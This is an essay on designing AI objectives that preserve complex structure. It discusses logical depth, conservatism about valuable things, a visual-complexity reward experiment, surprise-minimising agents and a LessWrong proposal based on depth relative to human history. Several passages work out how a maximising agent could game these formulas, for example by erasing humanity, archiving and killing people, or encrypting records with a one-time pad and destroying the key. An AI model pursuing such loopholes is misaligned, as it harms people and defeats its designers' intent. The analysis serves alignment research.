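Vidal and Delahaye argue that the things people already try to keep, such as living beings, books, works of art and scientific theories, share a long history of computation, if one counts the interactions that built them as computing steps. The longer this history, the harder the object would be to rebuild, and the more valuable it is. The history counts only if there is no shortcut to the same object, so spending ten years sculpting a plain cube doesn't make it more valuable. Information content doesn't explain the value of these things, since random noise contains more information. Energy doesn't explain it either, since an aluminium ingot takes a lot of energy to produce but is simple, and no energy flows through a finished painting. Vidal and Delahaye also cite the slow growth law, which means that nobody can quickly replace a deep object, one with a long history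 of this kind.

Vidal and Delahaye's main evidence is that the theory matches judgements people already make. Killing a person destroys a unique and very deep structure. A member of an endangered species deserves more care than one animal among millions, because nobody could recover the species' complexity after extinction. Taste is a harder case, since many readers prefer an airport novel to a Nobel prize-winning one. They reply that a reader forced to destroy the last copy of one or the other might still keep the prize-winner. The theory also has consequences few people would accept, such as some people having more value than others. A later section discusses these.

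The argument doesn't show that something is valuable because it would take a lot of work to rebuild. That work matters only if somebody will want the thing back, and a computer could spend a year producing a deep string that nobody would ever miss. Vidal and Delahaye partly address this problem by pointing to future uses. Non-Euclidean geometry had no practical use until physicists needed it for relativity, and arithmetic later became the basis of modern cryptography. But this makes structure valuable as a means to something else, which is a weaker claim than the one they set out to defend.

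The weaker claim may be enough for the designer of an AI agent. Suppose p is the chance that anyone will want an object back, and D is the number of steps needed to rebuild it. If the agent destroys the object, the expected number of steps needed to undo the destruction is p × D. An agent that knows nothing about human preferences can't estimate p, but if it treats p as the same for every object, it can still rank objects by D and take the most care with those that are hardest to rebuild. The ranking depends on that assumption. If people are far more likely to want a plain wedding ring back than an intricate log file, the agent will protect the wrong things.

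### Preserve, augment, promote

Vidal and Delahaye derive three imperatives from the value of organised complexity: preserve what exists, augment it, and "recursively promote" it, which means supporting whatever helps to preserve and augment it. They illustrate recursive promotion with the example of a composer. Writing a piece of music creates complexity, and recording it makes it less likely to disappear. Founding a library protects many recordings, and supporting a government that collects taxes for libraries protects the libraries.

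Recursive promotion covers things with little structure of their own. A library's security system is much simpler than its books, and the Earth's climate isn't alive, but damage to either would put deep structures at risk. A preservation term that only measures the structure of objects would cover such things indirectly at best. If an agent switches off the sprinklers in an archive, the measured structure stays the same until there is a fire. An agent that maximises long-run reward has some reason to leave the sprinklers on only if it can foresee the fire. Even then, with a discount factor of 0.99, a loss 500 steps away counts for less than 1% of its undiscounted value.

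The imperative to preserve allows some destruction. Vidal and Delahaye accept that keeping a thing's function can be enough, so losing vacuum-tube computers is acceptable because today's computers can do the same operations. The two would also delete data that is easy to reconstruct, such as the large tables of prime numbers that mathematicians published as important works in the nineteenth century. Modern algorithms generate primes so quickly that storing these tables wastes memory.

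This last example fits badly with logical depth. Vidal and Delahaye themselves list the sequence of primes as a deep string, and its depth is a mathematical fact that no new algorithm can change. Only the practical effort of rebuilding the table with known methods fell. If that effort is what matters, the measure has to depend on the available technology, and an agent will have less reason to preserve things as it gets better at rebuilding them.

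### Two libraries with a book in common

Copies complicate the imperatives further. If a hundred copies of a book exist, Vidal and Delahaye consider it less serious to destroy one of them than to destroy the last. How much less depends on how one adds up depth across the world. They divide the world into components, such as people, countries or galaxies, and describe five possible goals:

- **Global:** maximise the depth of all components taken together.
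- **Additive:** maximise the sum of their separate depths.
- **Egalitarian:** maximise the depth of the least deep component.
- **Elitist:** maximise the depth of the deepest component.
- **Nashian:** maximise the product of the depths.

Suppose libraries A and B each hold a copy of the same book, which has a depth of 10. Library A also has a unique book with a depth of 6, and library B has one with a depth of 2. If we assume for simplicity that the depths of unrelated books add up, library A has a depth of 16 and library B has a depth of 12. Together they have a depth of only 18, because the second copy of the shared book adds almost nothing.

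| What happens | Global | Additive | Egalitarian | Elitist | Nashian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 | 28 | 12 | 16 | 192 |
| A loses its copy of the shared book | 18 | 18 | 6 | 12 | 72 |
| B loses its copy of the shared book | 18 | 18 | 2 | 16 | 32 |
| Both lose the shared book | 8 | 8 | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| A loses its unique book | 12 | 22 | 10 | 12 | 120 |
| B loses its unique book | 16 | 26 | 10 | 16 | 160 |

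The global score stays the same when one copy of the shared book is lost and falls by 10 when the last copy is lost. The additive score falls by 10 for each copy lost, so it falls more for the loss of a duplicate than for the permanent loss of A's unique book. B has no effect on the elitist score as long as A remains deeper. The egalitarian score drops to 10 whichever unique book is lost, although one is three times as deep as the other. If only one library loses a book, the Nashian score falls most when B loses the shared one, because B has so little else. However, if the components included an empty library with a score of 0, the Nashian product would be 0 from the start and no loss would change it.

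Vidal and Delahaye don't choose between the five, since there are arguments for each. The global goal follows most naturally from the work needed to rebuild what is lost, because copying a surviving book takes almost no work. But this goal gives no direct credit for making a loss less likely. If each copy of a book has an independent 1% chance of burning in a given year, a second copy reduces the chance of losing the book from 1% to 0.01%. The global score is the same with one copy as with two, and falls only when none is left. The imperative of recursive promotion would count the second copy as a benefit, and Vidal and Delahaye note that copies also let more people build on existing work.

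### Floridi's equal claims

In *Information Ethics, its Nature and Scope*, the philosopher Luciano Floridi extends moral protection to far more than deep structures. He describes everything that exists as an informational object, a package of data and the operations it can perform. Each object, including paintings, books, stars and stones, has a minimal right to exist and develop, which other considerations can override. Floridi uses "entropy" to mean any destruction or corruption of these objects, which differs from its meaning in physics. *Entropy-based Information Ethics* lists four laws for the "infosphere", the environment made up of all informational objects. Agents ought not to cause entropy in the infosphere, and ought to prevent it, remove it, and promote "information welfare" by increasing the quantity, quality and variety of information.

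Vidal and Delahaye object to basing an ethics on meaningful, truthful information because such information is hard to define. The objection doesn't really apply to Floridi's chapter, which moves from meaningful content to entities of every kind. For an AI agent, a more important difference is that logical depth comes in degrees. If a robot has to break either a stone or a painting to finish its task, Floridi's principle gives both the same initial claim and leaves the decision to other considerations, while logical depth ranks the painting higher.

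### When something old blocks something more complex

The imperative to preserve conflicts with the imperative to augment when an old structure stands in the way of a more complex one. Vidal and Delahaye concede that preserving may sometimes matter less than augmenting or promoting, but they don't say by how much.

The level term rewards the amount of structure present at every step, so whether an agent replaces a structure with a higher-scoring one depends on how much it discounts future reward. Suppose an old building scores 10 and its replacement would score 11, but the site would stand empty for five steps in between. An agent that keeps the old building receives 10 at every step, while one that replaces it receives nothing for five steps and 11 at every step afterwards. Replacement yields more discounted reward if 11γ⁵ > 10, which requires a discount factor γ above about 0.981.

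The work of rebuilding is no reason to object to this, because the agent has already done that work and ended up with something deeper. The slow growth law only delays a patient agent, which can take as long as the replacement needs. Anyone who still thinks the old building should stay needs a different argument.

In *Rescuing conservatism*, the political philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) defended a bias towards keeping valuable things that already exist, even when something more valuable could replace them. *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement* (Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu, 2013) illustrates this bias with Michelangelo's *David*. Imagine that Michelangelo had carved it from a unique material, and later realised that he could destroy it and use the material for a sculpture of Eve. Everyone agrees that *Eve* would be better, and he is certain to finish it. On Cohen's view, he should still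 leave *David* alone.

According to *Conservatisms about the Valuable* (Nebel, 2021), Cohen distinguishes a valuable thing from the value it carries. Someone who happily exchanges a fine statue for a slightly better one treats the first as a mere container for beauty. If the statue is valuable for its own sake, its destruction is a reason for regret even when a more beautiful one replaces it. Cohen also thought people could have reason to keep a thing because of their personal relationship to it, and that they should accept some things as given instead of trying to improve everything.

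One way to write this bias into a reward is to weight losses more heavily than gains:

change in reward = gains − (1 + b) × losses

Here b ≥ 0 is the strength of the bias, and the designer counts gains and losses separately for each object. The robot in the first example can smash a vase that scores 10 and arrange the pieces into a mosaic that scores 15. With b = 0, doing so gains it 5 points. With b = 0.5 it breaks even, and with b = 1 it loses 5 points and so has a reason to leave the vase alone. Cohen's bias corresponds to a finite b, since Pugh and colleagues report that he allowed a valuable enough replacement to justify the loss.

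### Does the bias really concern existing things?

Nebel doubts that Cohen's conclusion follows from his distinction. Suppose a collector values a dress because it belonged to Princess Diana, and loses it while acquiring another of Diana's dresses that is equally valuable for the same reason. The collector cares about the dresses for their own sake and not merely as containers of value, but it isn't obvious that the collector should regret the exchange. *Conservatism and Justified Attachment* (Quigley, 2024) reports a similar objection from Samuel Scheffler. Scheffler imagines a painter who cares about particular paintings but mainly wants to make new ones. She might destroy one of her paintings to make another that she knows will be worse. So caring about particular things doesn't by itself favour the ones that already exist.

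The bias also seems to protect too much. Nebel argues that people have no reason to make a sandcastle or a chalk drawing last forever, even if they could. He also imagines that scholars find a fake second book of Aristotle's *Poetics*, written by the medieval philosopher Averroes. They could bring back the lost original by destroying the fake. Cohen's principle gives them a reason to keep the fake, because it exists, and no reason to restore the original. A preservation term has the same problem if its baseline is always the latest state. After someone replaces an original, the term protects the replacement and penalises an agent for undoing the change.

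A thing's history may explain Cohen's cases better than its existence does. Pugh and colleagues change their example so that Michelangelo has enough material for both *David* and *Eve*. As soon as he finishes *Eve*, he thinks of something better, which he could make only by destroying *Eve*. Destroying *Eve* seems much easier to justify than destroying *David*, although both statues exist. Pugh and colleagues conclude that much of the resistance to destroying *David* comes from its long history with the people who have admired it. Sass, in *Value Conservatism and Its Challenge to Consequentialism*, points out that someone who only wants to maximise value can accept this conclusion. If historical significance makes a thing more valuable, *David* may already be worth more than the new *Eve* would be. But Sass adds that the reason to preserve historically significant things may still be especially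 strong compared with the reason to create more of them.

Quigley describes a thought experiment by the philosopher O'Brien that removes history and attachment from the question. It compares two universes in which a valuable object exists for an infinite time. In the first, the object has always existed until something destroys it at a certain moment. In the second, it comes into existence at that moment and lasts forever. Someone who prefers the second universe has a reason to avoid destruction that doesn't depend on anyone's feelings. Quigley accepts that some people have this preference but doubts that it is strong enough to explain how widely people share Cohen's bias. He instead explains the bias by saying that people become attached to the things in their lives, that losing them hurts, and that people who are always looking for improvements may be less happy than people who are content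 with what they have.

If Quigley is right, the bias gives little protection to life on a planet nobody has visited, because nobody has become attached to it. Cohen's argument also applies to valuable things in general, so it would justify protecting a simple old chapel as well as an intricate one. It supports counting losses object by object, but not using complexity as the measure. If an agent replaced *David* with a perfect copy, that would be a loss on Cohen's view, but logical depth would not register it.

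### An agent rewarded for complex images

The experiment by Buckley and colleagues is closer to augmenting structure than to preserving it. They were responding to Elon Musk's thought experiment about an AI that levels whole cities to grow more strawberries. They also wanted a reward that would help an agent learn faster.

Their measure uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it from the compressed version. The compressed version in this case consisted of 256 numbers. The encoder was a ResNet, an image-processing network with shortcuts between layers that make it possible to train very deep networks. Each layer contains many filters, and each filter produces a feature map, a grid that records how strongly a certain pattern appears in each part of the image. Buckley and colleagues cut each image into pieces of 512 by 512 pixels, ran each piece through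 the encoder, and added up the entropies of all the feature maps:

C = Σᵢ Σⱼ Σₖ H(i, j, k)

H(i, j, k) is the entropy of the map that filter k in layer j produces from piece i. They then rescaled the total to get the reward:

r = (C − C_min) / (C_max − C_min)

C_max is the highest value possible in theory, and C_min is the lowest value the agent has encountered so far. Because C_min can change, it creates an opportunity for reward hacking, which the section on gaming explains.

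Buckley and colleagues intended C to approximate effective complexity, which counts regularities and ignores noise. They argued that an autoencoder would reconstruct noise badly because noise can't pass through its narrow middle, and that accounting for reconstruction accuracy would therefore exclude noise. But the formula doesn't include reconstruction accuracy, so a screen of static won't necessarily get a low score.

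They tested the reward in a simplified world that uses images and unit values from the strategy game *Command & Conquer: Tiberian Sun*. In each battle, the agent sees an enemy unit and chooses a unit to fight it. For each side, the program divides the cost of the opposing unit by the time needed to destroy it, and the side with the higher result wins. After a victory, the program automatically fills the next square of land in the picture with buildings and units. After a defeat, it clears the square the agent most recently gained.

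The experiment compared four rewards. The last three also included the survival reward at the end of the episode.

- **Survival:** a single reward for reaching the end.
- **Perfect potential:** +1 for every battle won and −1 for every battle lost.
- **Visual complexity:** the rescaled score r after every battle.
- **Visual entropy:** the number of different pixel values in the image.

An episode required 10, 20 or 40 victories. Buckley and colleagues ran 250 training sessions for each reward, using a standard learning algorithm, advantage actor-critic. During training the agent sometimes made random moves, but less often over time. They tested it at intervals in a separate environment and averaged the share of battles won across the 250 sessions.

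Agents rewarded for visual complexity learned about as fast as agents with the perfect potential. Their lead over the survival-only agents grew with episode length, as expected, since a single reward at the end gives less guidance when more battles come before it. At 40 battles, agents rewarded for visual entropy learned faster than the survival-only agents but clearly slower than those rewarded for complexity.

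Buckley and colleagues worried that stronger units might simply have more complicated pictures, so they repeated the comparison with Cartpole, a standard exercise in which an agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. The episodes lasted 50, 100 or 200 steps. As the agent succeeded at balancing the pole, buildings filled the same Tiberian Sun landscape. Visual complexity again performed about as well as the perfect potential, but this time visual entropy did better than both, and its lead over visual complexity grew with the length of the episodes. They suggest that noise in the entropy reward led the agent to explore more, which helps in a simple task, but they didn't test this explanation separately.

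The Cartpole version rules out a link between strong units and complicated pictures, but a more important link remains, because success adds buildings to the picture in both tasks. Any measure that rises with the number of buildings will give the agent feedback on its progress long before the reward at the end. Counting pixel values did this too, though it doesn't seriously measure complexity. The results are good evidence that frequent feedback speeds up learning, but weak evidence that the feedback is useful because it measures complexity.

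The experiment also didn't test whether an agent spares structures that aren't its own. The agent advances onto undeveloped land, and the only buildings that disappear are ones it has gained. It chooses only which unit to send into battle, so it can't decide to demolish anything. A more relevant test would place a neutral village on the land ahead and let the agent choose whether to build over it or around it. As with the vase and the mosaic, the agent would have a reason to replace the village if its own base looked more complex.

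### Agents that preserve order

*Emergent behavior by minimizing chaos* (Berseth, 2020) describes surprise-minimising reinforcement learning (SMiRL), which rewards an agent for keeping its surroundings predictable. The agent estimates how likely each state is from the states it has seen so far. When it reaches a state, its reward is the probability it had estimated for that state, so familiar states bring more reward. It then updates the estimate to include that state.

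Berseth argues that the real world is disruptive enough that an agent has to learn useful skills to keep things the same. For example, an agent in changing weather can make its days more predictable by building a house. In the block-stacking game Tetris, the SMiRL agent learned to clear rows because a board that fills up produces unfamiliar states. After 2,000 rounds of training, it played almost perfectly, about as well as an agent rewarded directly for the game's goal. An agent rewarded for novelty made ever more varied patterns of blocks, and its scores got worse. SMiRL agents also learned to dodge fireballs in a version of Doom and to brace themselves at the edge of a cliff.

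These agents preserve order, which isn't the same as complexity. In Tetris, the agent succeeds by removing what has accumulated on the board. An unchanging bare room is as rewarding as an unchanging library, and a growing garden may be less rewarding than a paved yard because the garden keeps producing new states.

What counts as familiar can also change. In a minimal version of SMiRL, the agent's reward is the share of past steps it spent in its current state. Suppose the agent has seen an intact vase for ten steps and then breaks it. Its reward drops from 1 to 0 because it has never seen the broken vase before. But after n steps with the broken vase, the next reward is n / (10 + n), which reaches one half after ten steps and keeps rising. The loss therefore shrinks as the broken vase becomes familiar, whereas under a preservation term with a fixed baseline it would stay the same.

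### Would a capable agent preserve complexity anyway?

Some writers on AI risk think designers may not need a preservation term, because a sufficiently intelligent agent would keep complex things as a source of information. Even an agent whose only goal is to make paperclips can pursue that goal better if it understands the world better, and learning about the world means finding patterns in data. The agent's own simulations add little, the argument goes, because they only work out the consequences of rules it already knows. It needs complex systems that it didn't create. These are rare in a mostly empty universe, and life on Earth, including human civilisation, is the richest one anyone has found.

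The paperclip agent may one day meet a rival with different goals, and it can't know in advance which patterns would help it then. So it has a reason to leave humanity in place, once its own survival is secure. It also has a reason to interfere as little as possible, because interference would contaminate the data, much as text written by one language model can distort the training of the next. A related argument is that an agent uncertain about the rewards in its environment should hesitate to destroy something that might turn out to be valuable.

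Even if all this is true, the agent might not keep people as they are. A free and happy society is unlikely to be the arrangement of matter that produces the most useful information. An agent might learn more from people it forced to invent things, from organisms it engineered, or from a carefully designed chaotic machine.

The agent could also record the information and discard the original. For example, it could scan people atom by atom, store the result, and use their matter for something else. How bad this would be depends partly on how much detail it keeps. If the agent stores enough to recreate a person later, it has done something like freezing them, but if it calculates a few statistics and deletes the rest, it has killed them. An agent that only needs the information has no reason to keep more detail than its goal requires.

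A defender of the argument can answer that a scan captures only one moment. To predict what a forest or society will do next, the agent must either simulate it or keep watching the real one, and watching may take far fewer resources. This gives the agent a reason to wait, but only while it expects what it would learn to be worth more than the land, energy and materials it could take. That reason weakens as its model of the forest improves, because it has less left to learn and the land is still as useful as before.

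Some preservation terms fail if the agent copies a structure before destroying it. A forest and a complete scan of it, measured together, are hardly deeper than the scan alone, so under the global goal the agent could scan the forest, cut it down and lose almost nothing. The additive goal doesn't prevent this either. If the forest scores 10, adding the scan as a separate component raises the sum to 20, and cutting down the forest returns it to 10. A term that compares each object with its own baseline would still deduct the full 10 points for the loss of the forest.

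## Logical depth relative to human history as an objective

Logical depth alone gives no special weight to people. An agent rewarded for the total depth of the world could take a city apart and use the material for a computer that produces something deeper. *Proposal: Use logical depth relative to human history as objective function for superintelligence*, a post by the user sbenthall on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, tried to solve this problem by measuring depth relative to human history. He wrote it within days of hearing a talk by Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher who argues that a very capable AI with a badly chosen goal could wipe out humanity. MIRI, the research institute that arranged the talk, announced it for 12 September in *Nick Bostrom to speak about Superintelligence at UC Berkeley* (2014), so the post is from the middle of that month.

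In 2014, sbenthall, apparently Sebastian Benthall of UC Berkeley's School of Information, started from the possibility that an AI could make itself superintelligent and destroy humanity. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2017) later considered and rejected that possibility. sbenthall imagined a "supercontroller", a machine that is arbitrarily good at maximising whatever function its designers give it, and asked which function would be safe. He defined a disaster as the end of human history. If a machine kills everyone and wipes out all memory of them to make paperclips more efficiently, it is as if people had never existed. He wanted a function that would keep human history going without anyone having to write down what humans value.

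### The first formula

The proposal relies on relative logical depth, D(x/w). Unlike in ordinary depth, D(x), the program that outputs x receives w as an input and may not contain anything it could have worked out from w. Suppose w is a table that took a year to compute, and x is the same table with one more row. D(x) is about a year, while D(x/w) is only the time needed to compute the last row. If w is unrelated to x, the two depths are about equal.

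The post proposes that the machine maximise

f(u) = D(u/h) / D(u)

In this objective, u is the future state of the universe and h is a digital record of human society at a certain time. The depth D(u/h) remains finite even if something happens that nobody could predict from h, such as an astronomical event, because the program can contain that extra information. One commenter had worried that the depth would be infinite or undefined in such a case.

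The numerator was meant to reward an interesting future that builds on what humanity has done so far, and the denominator to penalise depth from other sources, such as computers made from people's atoms. sbenthall thought the formula might be too conservative, and might make the machine needlessly hostile to extraterrestrial life, whose history is independent of ours.

A simple example shows that the formula does the opposite. Let D(h) be 40, and assume that depths add up, a simplification sbenthall also used. If human history continues and adds another 60, then D(u) is 100, D(u/h) is 60, and f is 0.6. If the machine instead erases every trace of humanity and computes something unrelated with a depth of 100, knowing h doesn't help compute u, so D(u/h) is also 100 and f is 1. The machine would therefore choose erasure. Unrelated computation adds equally to the numerator and denominator, which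 moves the ratio closer to 1. Even if human history continued, adding an alien civilisation with a depth of 50 would raise f from 60/100 to 110/150, or about 0.73.

Only late in the discussion did sbenthall recognise that he had the formula backwards. His earlier replies assume that it works as intended.

### Brains, factories and archives

A commenter called Manfred asked why the best future under such a formula should contain people. The machine could overwrite a human brain so that its neurons encode the running times of all the programs that halt within some enormous number of steps. Working out those times would take a huge amount of computation, so the brain would be extremely deep. In reply, sbenthall said the formula would penalise the overwritten brain because it would raise D(u), the denominator. Manfred accepted that he had overlooked it, but the reply is wrong. If the new contents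 add 900 to both depths in the example, f rises from 0.6 to 960/1,000, or 0.96.

Manfred then suggested that the machine could use living people as parts of a computer. Each person would follow simple rules, and together they would carry out a deep computation unrelated to their lives. According to sbenthall, the formula would not favour this arrangement, because the depth of its results would not come from humanity in particular. He contrasted it with a world in which everyone makes ever more elaborate art about the human condition. In that world, he argued, people's nature and history would be part of the computation.

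Manfred saw no reason why the two worlds should differ predictably in depth. The factory looks simple only when described in terms of jobs and rules. At the level of atoms, a person following rules is as complicated as a person dancing. By then sbenthall himself wondered whether he had got the mathematics wrong. If h helps to compute the art but not the factory's results, f is *lower* for the art.

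Another commenter asked why the machine couldn't scan everyone's brain, store the scans in a secure facility, kill everyone and start again. This might even protect the information better against accidents. sbenthall replied that starting again without using what humanity had achieved would raise D(u) efficiently but D(u/h) inefficiently, so the formula would not favour it. But if the archive survives with its depth of 40 and the machine adds 60 of unrelated computation, D(u) is 100 and D(u/h) is 60. These are the same values as when human history continues, so the formula gives both outcomes the same score.

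He also said that if the archive made humanity more resilient until some later time, it would count as maintaining human existence, much like freezing sick people until doctors find a cure. The machine could therefore kill everyone as long as it kept a backup, which makes the proposal much weaker than it first appears.

The same commenter pointed out that a machine could make use of human history by doing the opposite of what people would have done. This objection applies to any formula based on relative depth. Once a program has worked out what people want, it needs only one more short step to work out the opposite. A world that frustrates every human wish could therefore have nearly the same depth relative to h as a world that fulfils them all.

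### The stubbed toe

A commenter also objected that the formula gives no reason to expect the better outcome to score higher when the difference is small, such as whether somebody stubs a toe a minute from now. If the formula gets many such cases wrong, the commenter argued, a small step that raises the score may well make the world worse. The commenter added that designers couldn't test the formula on a weak AI, because a weak AI that followed it would not improve anyone's life. They would have to give it to a powerful AI without knowing whether the result would be good. If, for example, people produced the most depth when they were in pain and thinking frantically, the machine would create many people and torture them.

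The reply was that the formula is meant to preserve human existence, and humanity survives even though people stub their toes all the time. The commenter found it suspicious that a solution to the big problem couldn't solve the small one, since ranking two outcomes should be easier than ranking one outcome above everything a powerful intelligence might invent.

On the ranking, sbenthall has a point. A term that preserves a vase doesn't have to evaluate what happens to toes, because its designer can leave such matters to the rest of the reward. However, he proposed his formula as the machine's whole objective, so no other term would cover them. He also didn't answer the argument that nobody can run a trial with all of human history at stake, whereas a designer can test a vase-preserving term by putting a robot in a room with a vase.

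### The one-time pad

Manfred's most technical objection uses a one-time pad, which encrypts a deep text with a random key, to show that a string can be shallow on its own but very deep relative to h.

Manfred described two spies. Alice knows a long, nearly random string and wants to write something that is deep for anyone who knows the string, but looks shallow to Bob, who doesn't. A supercontroller could do the same thing, with human history as the secret string:

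1. It runs a short program for 10¹² steps to produce a deep message, m, of a million bits.
2. It takes a million random bits, k, from the record of human history. Any detailed record contains plenty of accidents to use, such as the exact shape of every signature.
3. It encrypts m with k. If m starts with 1100 and k starts with 0110, the result starts with 1010.
4. It leaves the result in the world and erases k everywhere outside its own record.

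To anyone without k, the result is a random string and therefore shallow. If we ignore the rest of the universe, D(u) is about 10⁶, the time needed to print the string. With h as a free input, a much shorter program can compute m and combine it with k, but computing m takes 10¹² steps. A program that prints the string directly would be faster, but it is now far too long to qualify. D(u/h) is therefore about 10¹², and f is about a million.

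This contradicts sbenthall's claim that f always lies between 0 and 1. He assumed that knowing h could only make u easier to compute, but it can only make the shortest program for u shorter, and a shorter program may be much slower.

The erasure in step 4 is essential because if k survives anywhere, u contains both the encrypted message and its key. In that case u is deep even without h, and the ratio falls back below 1. The machine would therefore have a reason to destroy the human details it used as the key. It could fill the universe with what looks like random noise and score a million times higher than it would by letting people live.

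In his reply, sbenthall agreed that something was seriously wrong with his formulas, but thought the example might not apply. He argued that if a string y is random and shallow, knowing y doesn't change the depth of x, because adding noise to a program doesn't change how long it takes to run. Human history is deep, so he expected it to behave differently. His claim about random strings is true only if x is unrelated to y, and in the example Alice builds her message from the key. A deep history can also contain random parts, and the machine needs only those.

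### Two revisions

By then sbenthall had already changed the formula once, in reply to an earlier and vaguer version of Manfred's objection. His second formula was

(D(h) + D(u/h)) / D(u)

The formula was meant to favour a future that makes full use of the depth humanity has already produced. If human history continues in the example, the formula gives (40 + 60)/100 = 1. If the machine erases humanity and computes something unrelated, it gives (40 + 100)/100 = 1.4, so the formula still favours erasure. The formula also creates a new problem. D(h) is constant, so the machine can make the ratio very large by making D(u) very small. A universe reduced to uniform dust with a depth of 1 would score (40 + 1)/1 = 41. On these simple assumptions, the desired future has the lowest possible score, so minimising the formula would have worked better.

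After the one-time pad, sbenthall considered minimising D(u/h) alone, but he saw that this might lead to what he called "globe-flattening shallowness". He then suggested maximising

D(u) − D(u/h)

This is the number of steps that knowing human history saves in computing the universe. He noted that it is more or less the opposite of his original proposal. The table compares the three formulas, again with D(h) = 40. In the last row, the encrypted computation has a depth of 60 relative to h.

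| Future | D(u) | D(u/h) | First formula | Second formula | Third formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human history continues | 100 | 60 | 0.6 | 1 | 40 |
| The machine erases humanity and computes something unrelated | 100 | 100 | 1 | 1.4 | 0 |
| The machine reduces everything to dust | 1 | 1 | 1 | 41 | 0 |
| Everything stops and stays as it is in h | 40 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 40 |
| The machine archives people, kills them and computes something unrelated | 100 | 60 | 0.6 | 1 | 40 |
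| The machine fills the world with encrypted static | 1 | 60 | 60 | 100 | −59 |

The third formula is the best of the three. It gives no reward for erasing humanity or flattening the world, and the one-time pad trick now lowers the machine's score. But it gives the same score to a living human future, a world where everything has stopped, and an archive of dead people.

These ties follow from a general limit on the formula. In the first thread, sbenthall wrote that for a deep string w, D(x/w) is roughly greater than D(x) − D(w). It follows that D(u) − D(u/h) can't be much more than D(h). Once the machine has secured everything in the record, it gains nothing from letting history continue. The formula therefore works as a kind of preservation term with h as its baseline. It penalises the loss of human depth but doesn't reward new depth or extra copies. In his first post, sbenthall mentioned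 that one could replace h with a newer record as history progresses. That would protect later achievements too, but still wouldn't reward the machine for letting people achieve them.

### The third formula under criticism

A follow-up post, *Depth-based supercontroller objectives, take 2*, adopts the third formula and defends it by comparing two futures. In one, the processes that produced humanity run for another few thousand years. In the other, crystals cover the Earth and power the production of grey goo, a mass of self-copying machines. When the two have the same depth, the first scores higher because h is a useful starting point for computing it but not the second. The argument is sound for these two futures, but it doesn't address the frozen world or the archive.

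One commenter objected that humanity is also part of the crystals' history, since humans built the machine that made them. sbenthall replied that h must be part of the *most efficient* way of computing the result. If some other process could produce the crystals more quickly, knowing about humanity saves no time.

But the most efficient route might also bypass people in the future sbenthall wanted. Another commenter argued that physics and human brains are both very inefficient computers, so the shortest route from one state of the world to another would probably avoid simulating either. In response, sbenthall suggested measuring depth on a reference computer that simulates physics, so that no route would be faster than physics itself. That isn't guaranteed, because even a physics simulator can run ordinary programs, and a formula can quickly predict the results of some physical processes.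 He was also willing to let the machine move brains to more efficient hardware, as long as it preserved the process.

The thread's sharpest criticism of the third formula compares it to key stretching, in which programs that store passwords slow down attackers by putting each password through a scrambling function many thousands of times. The machine could do the same with h and fill the universe with the result. Someone who has h can start scrambling immediately, but anyone else must first reconstruct human history. If the scrambling is reversible, so that no information is lost, and takes 60 steps, then D(u) is about 100 and D(u/h) is about 60. The scrambled record therefore scores 40, as much as a living civilisation.

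In his answer, sbenthall asked whether the scrambled record would be random and therefore shallow. It would only look random, because a fairly short program could reconstruct h and then scramble it. He also objected that applying the function once and repeating the result everywhere would limit the depth of the universe. The critics replied that the machine could keep scrambling instead. In any case, the machine would gain little from the extra depth, because the score can't rise much above D(h).

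Another commenter imagined the machine putting people in stasis pods and superheating the moon. sbenthall replied that heat adds entropy, not depth, but then offered a stronger example, in which the machine freezes humanity and covers everything else with a deep fractal pattern of grey goo. He estimated that D(u/h) would then be about D(u) − D(h), and said the case might need a closer mathematical analysis. Under that estimate, the score is D(h), which is the maximum.

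The follow-up post also proposes an alternative to D. Ordinary depth depends only on the fastest program that qualifies, which might have little to do with what people consider essential. The alternative, D*, averages the running times of all programs that produce the string, giving more weight to those with simpler starting points. Slower processes would then count as well, including the one by which people work out what they would want if they knew more. He conceded that the formula would favour such a process only marginally. A plain average is also infinite for any string, because some programs wait for an enormous time before printing it, and these times grow much faster than the weights shrink.

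### Existence, values and the need for a proof

Much of the discussion concerned sbenthall's distinction between preventing the destruction of humanity and creating a utopia. He claimed to solve only the first problem. In the follow-up post, he described the set of all objectives that keep humanity in existence, and a subset of those that also lead to an acceptable future. He was confident that his third formula belonged to the larger set, and hoped that the version with D* belonged to the subset.

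The distinction is useful for judging preservation terms, because a term that only prevents irreversible loss can be valuable even if it doesn't lead to a good world. But whether a term prevents extinction depends on what counts as existence. A stored copy of humanity might count for sbenthall, while many people would call this extinction. They disagree about values, which the formula was meant to avoid. Critics also pointed out that some futures in which humanity survives are worse than extinction, such as the one with mass torture.

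The formula also depends on values because somebody has to decide what goes into h. In the follow-up thread, sbenthall answered that nobody needs to know what is essential about humanity. Designers can include everything that might matter, such as DNA, brains, culture and technology, and human values will be somewhere in the record. One commenter replied that designers with such a record could tell the machine not to let its contents cease to exist. Relative depth would then help only to define "cease to exist", which is a small problem compared with describing humanity. It might also make the machine focus on parts of the record that don't matter.

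The commenter VAuroch added that the designers need h before they switch the machine on, and that knowing what a complete description must contain would already solve much of the problem of specifying values. If AI develops slowly enough, sbenthall hoped, people could correct omissions along the way. VAuroch asked how people would notice the omissions without a better version of the record to compare it with.

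Manfred advised considering the proposal very unlikely to work until somebody had a toy model and a complete proof. The proof should show, without any "obvious" assumptions, that the formula preserves values, or at least the existence of some agent in a simple world. This was a reasonable demand, since three formulas that had seemed plausible in words turned out to reward things nobody wanted. In the first thread, sbenthall agreed that the idea needed both, and said he had written the post to look for related work and build intuition before a more formal attempt.

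Such a model could be very small, with a few cells containing a pattern that keeps changing, a record h of that pattern, and a machine that can let the pattern continue, stop it after storing a copy, or overwrite it. If the model limits how long programs may run, a computer can calculate a bounded version of both depths and find the action with the highest score. When depths add up, the third formula gives the same score for continuing the pattern and for storing a copy. A proof would therefore need a formula that distinguishes a running process from a record of it.

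## The case for preserving options instead of structure

A robot that breaks a vase cannot restore it, so it loses every future in which the vase is whole. That can be a reason to spare the vase even if nobody has measured its structure. Several researchers therefore penalise the loss of such possibilities, using formulas that do not include structure.

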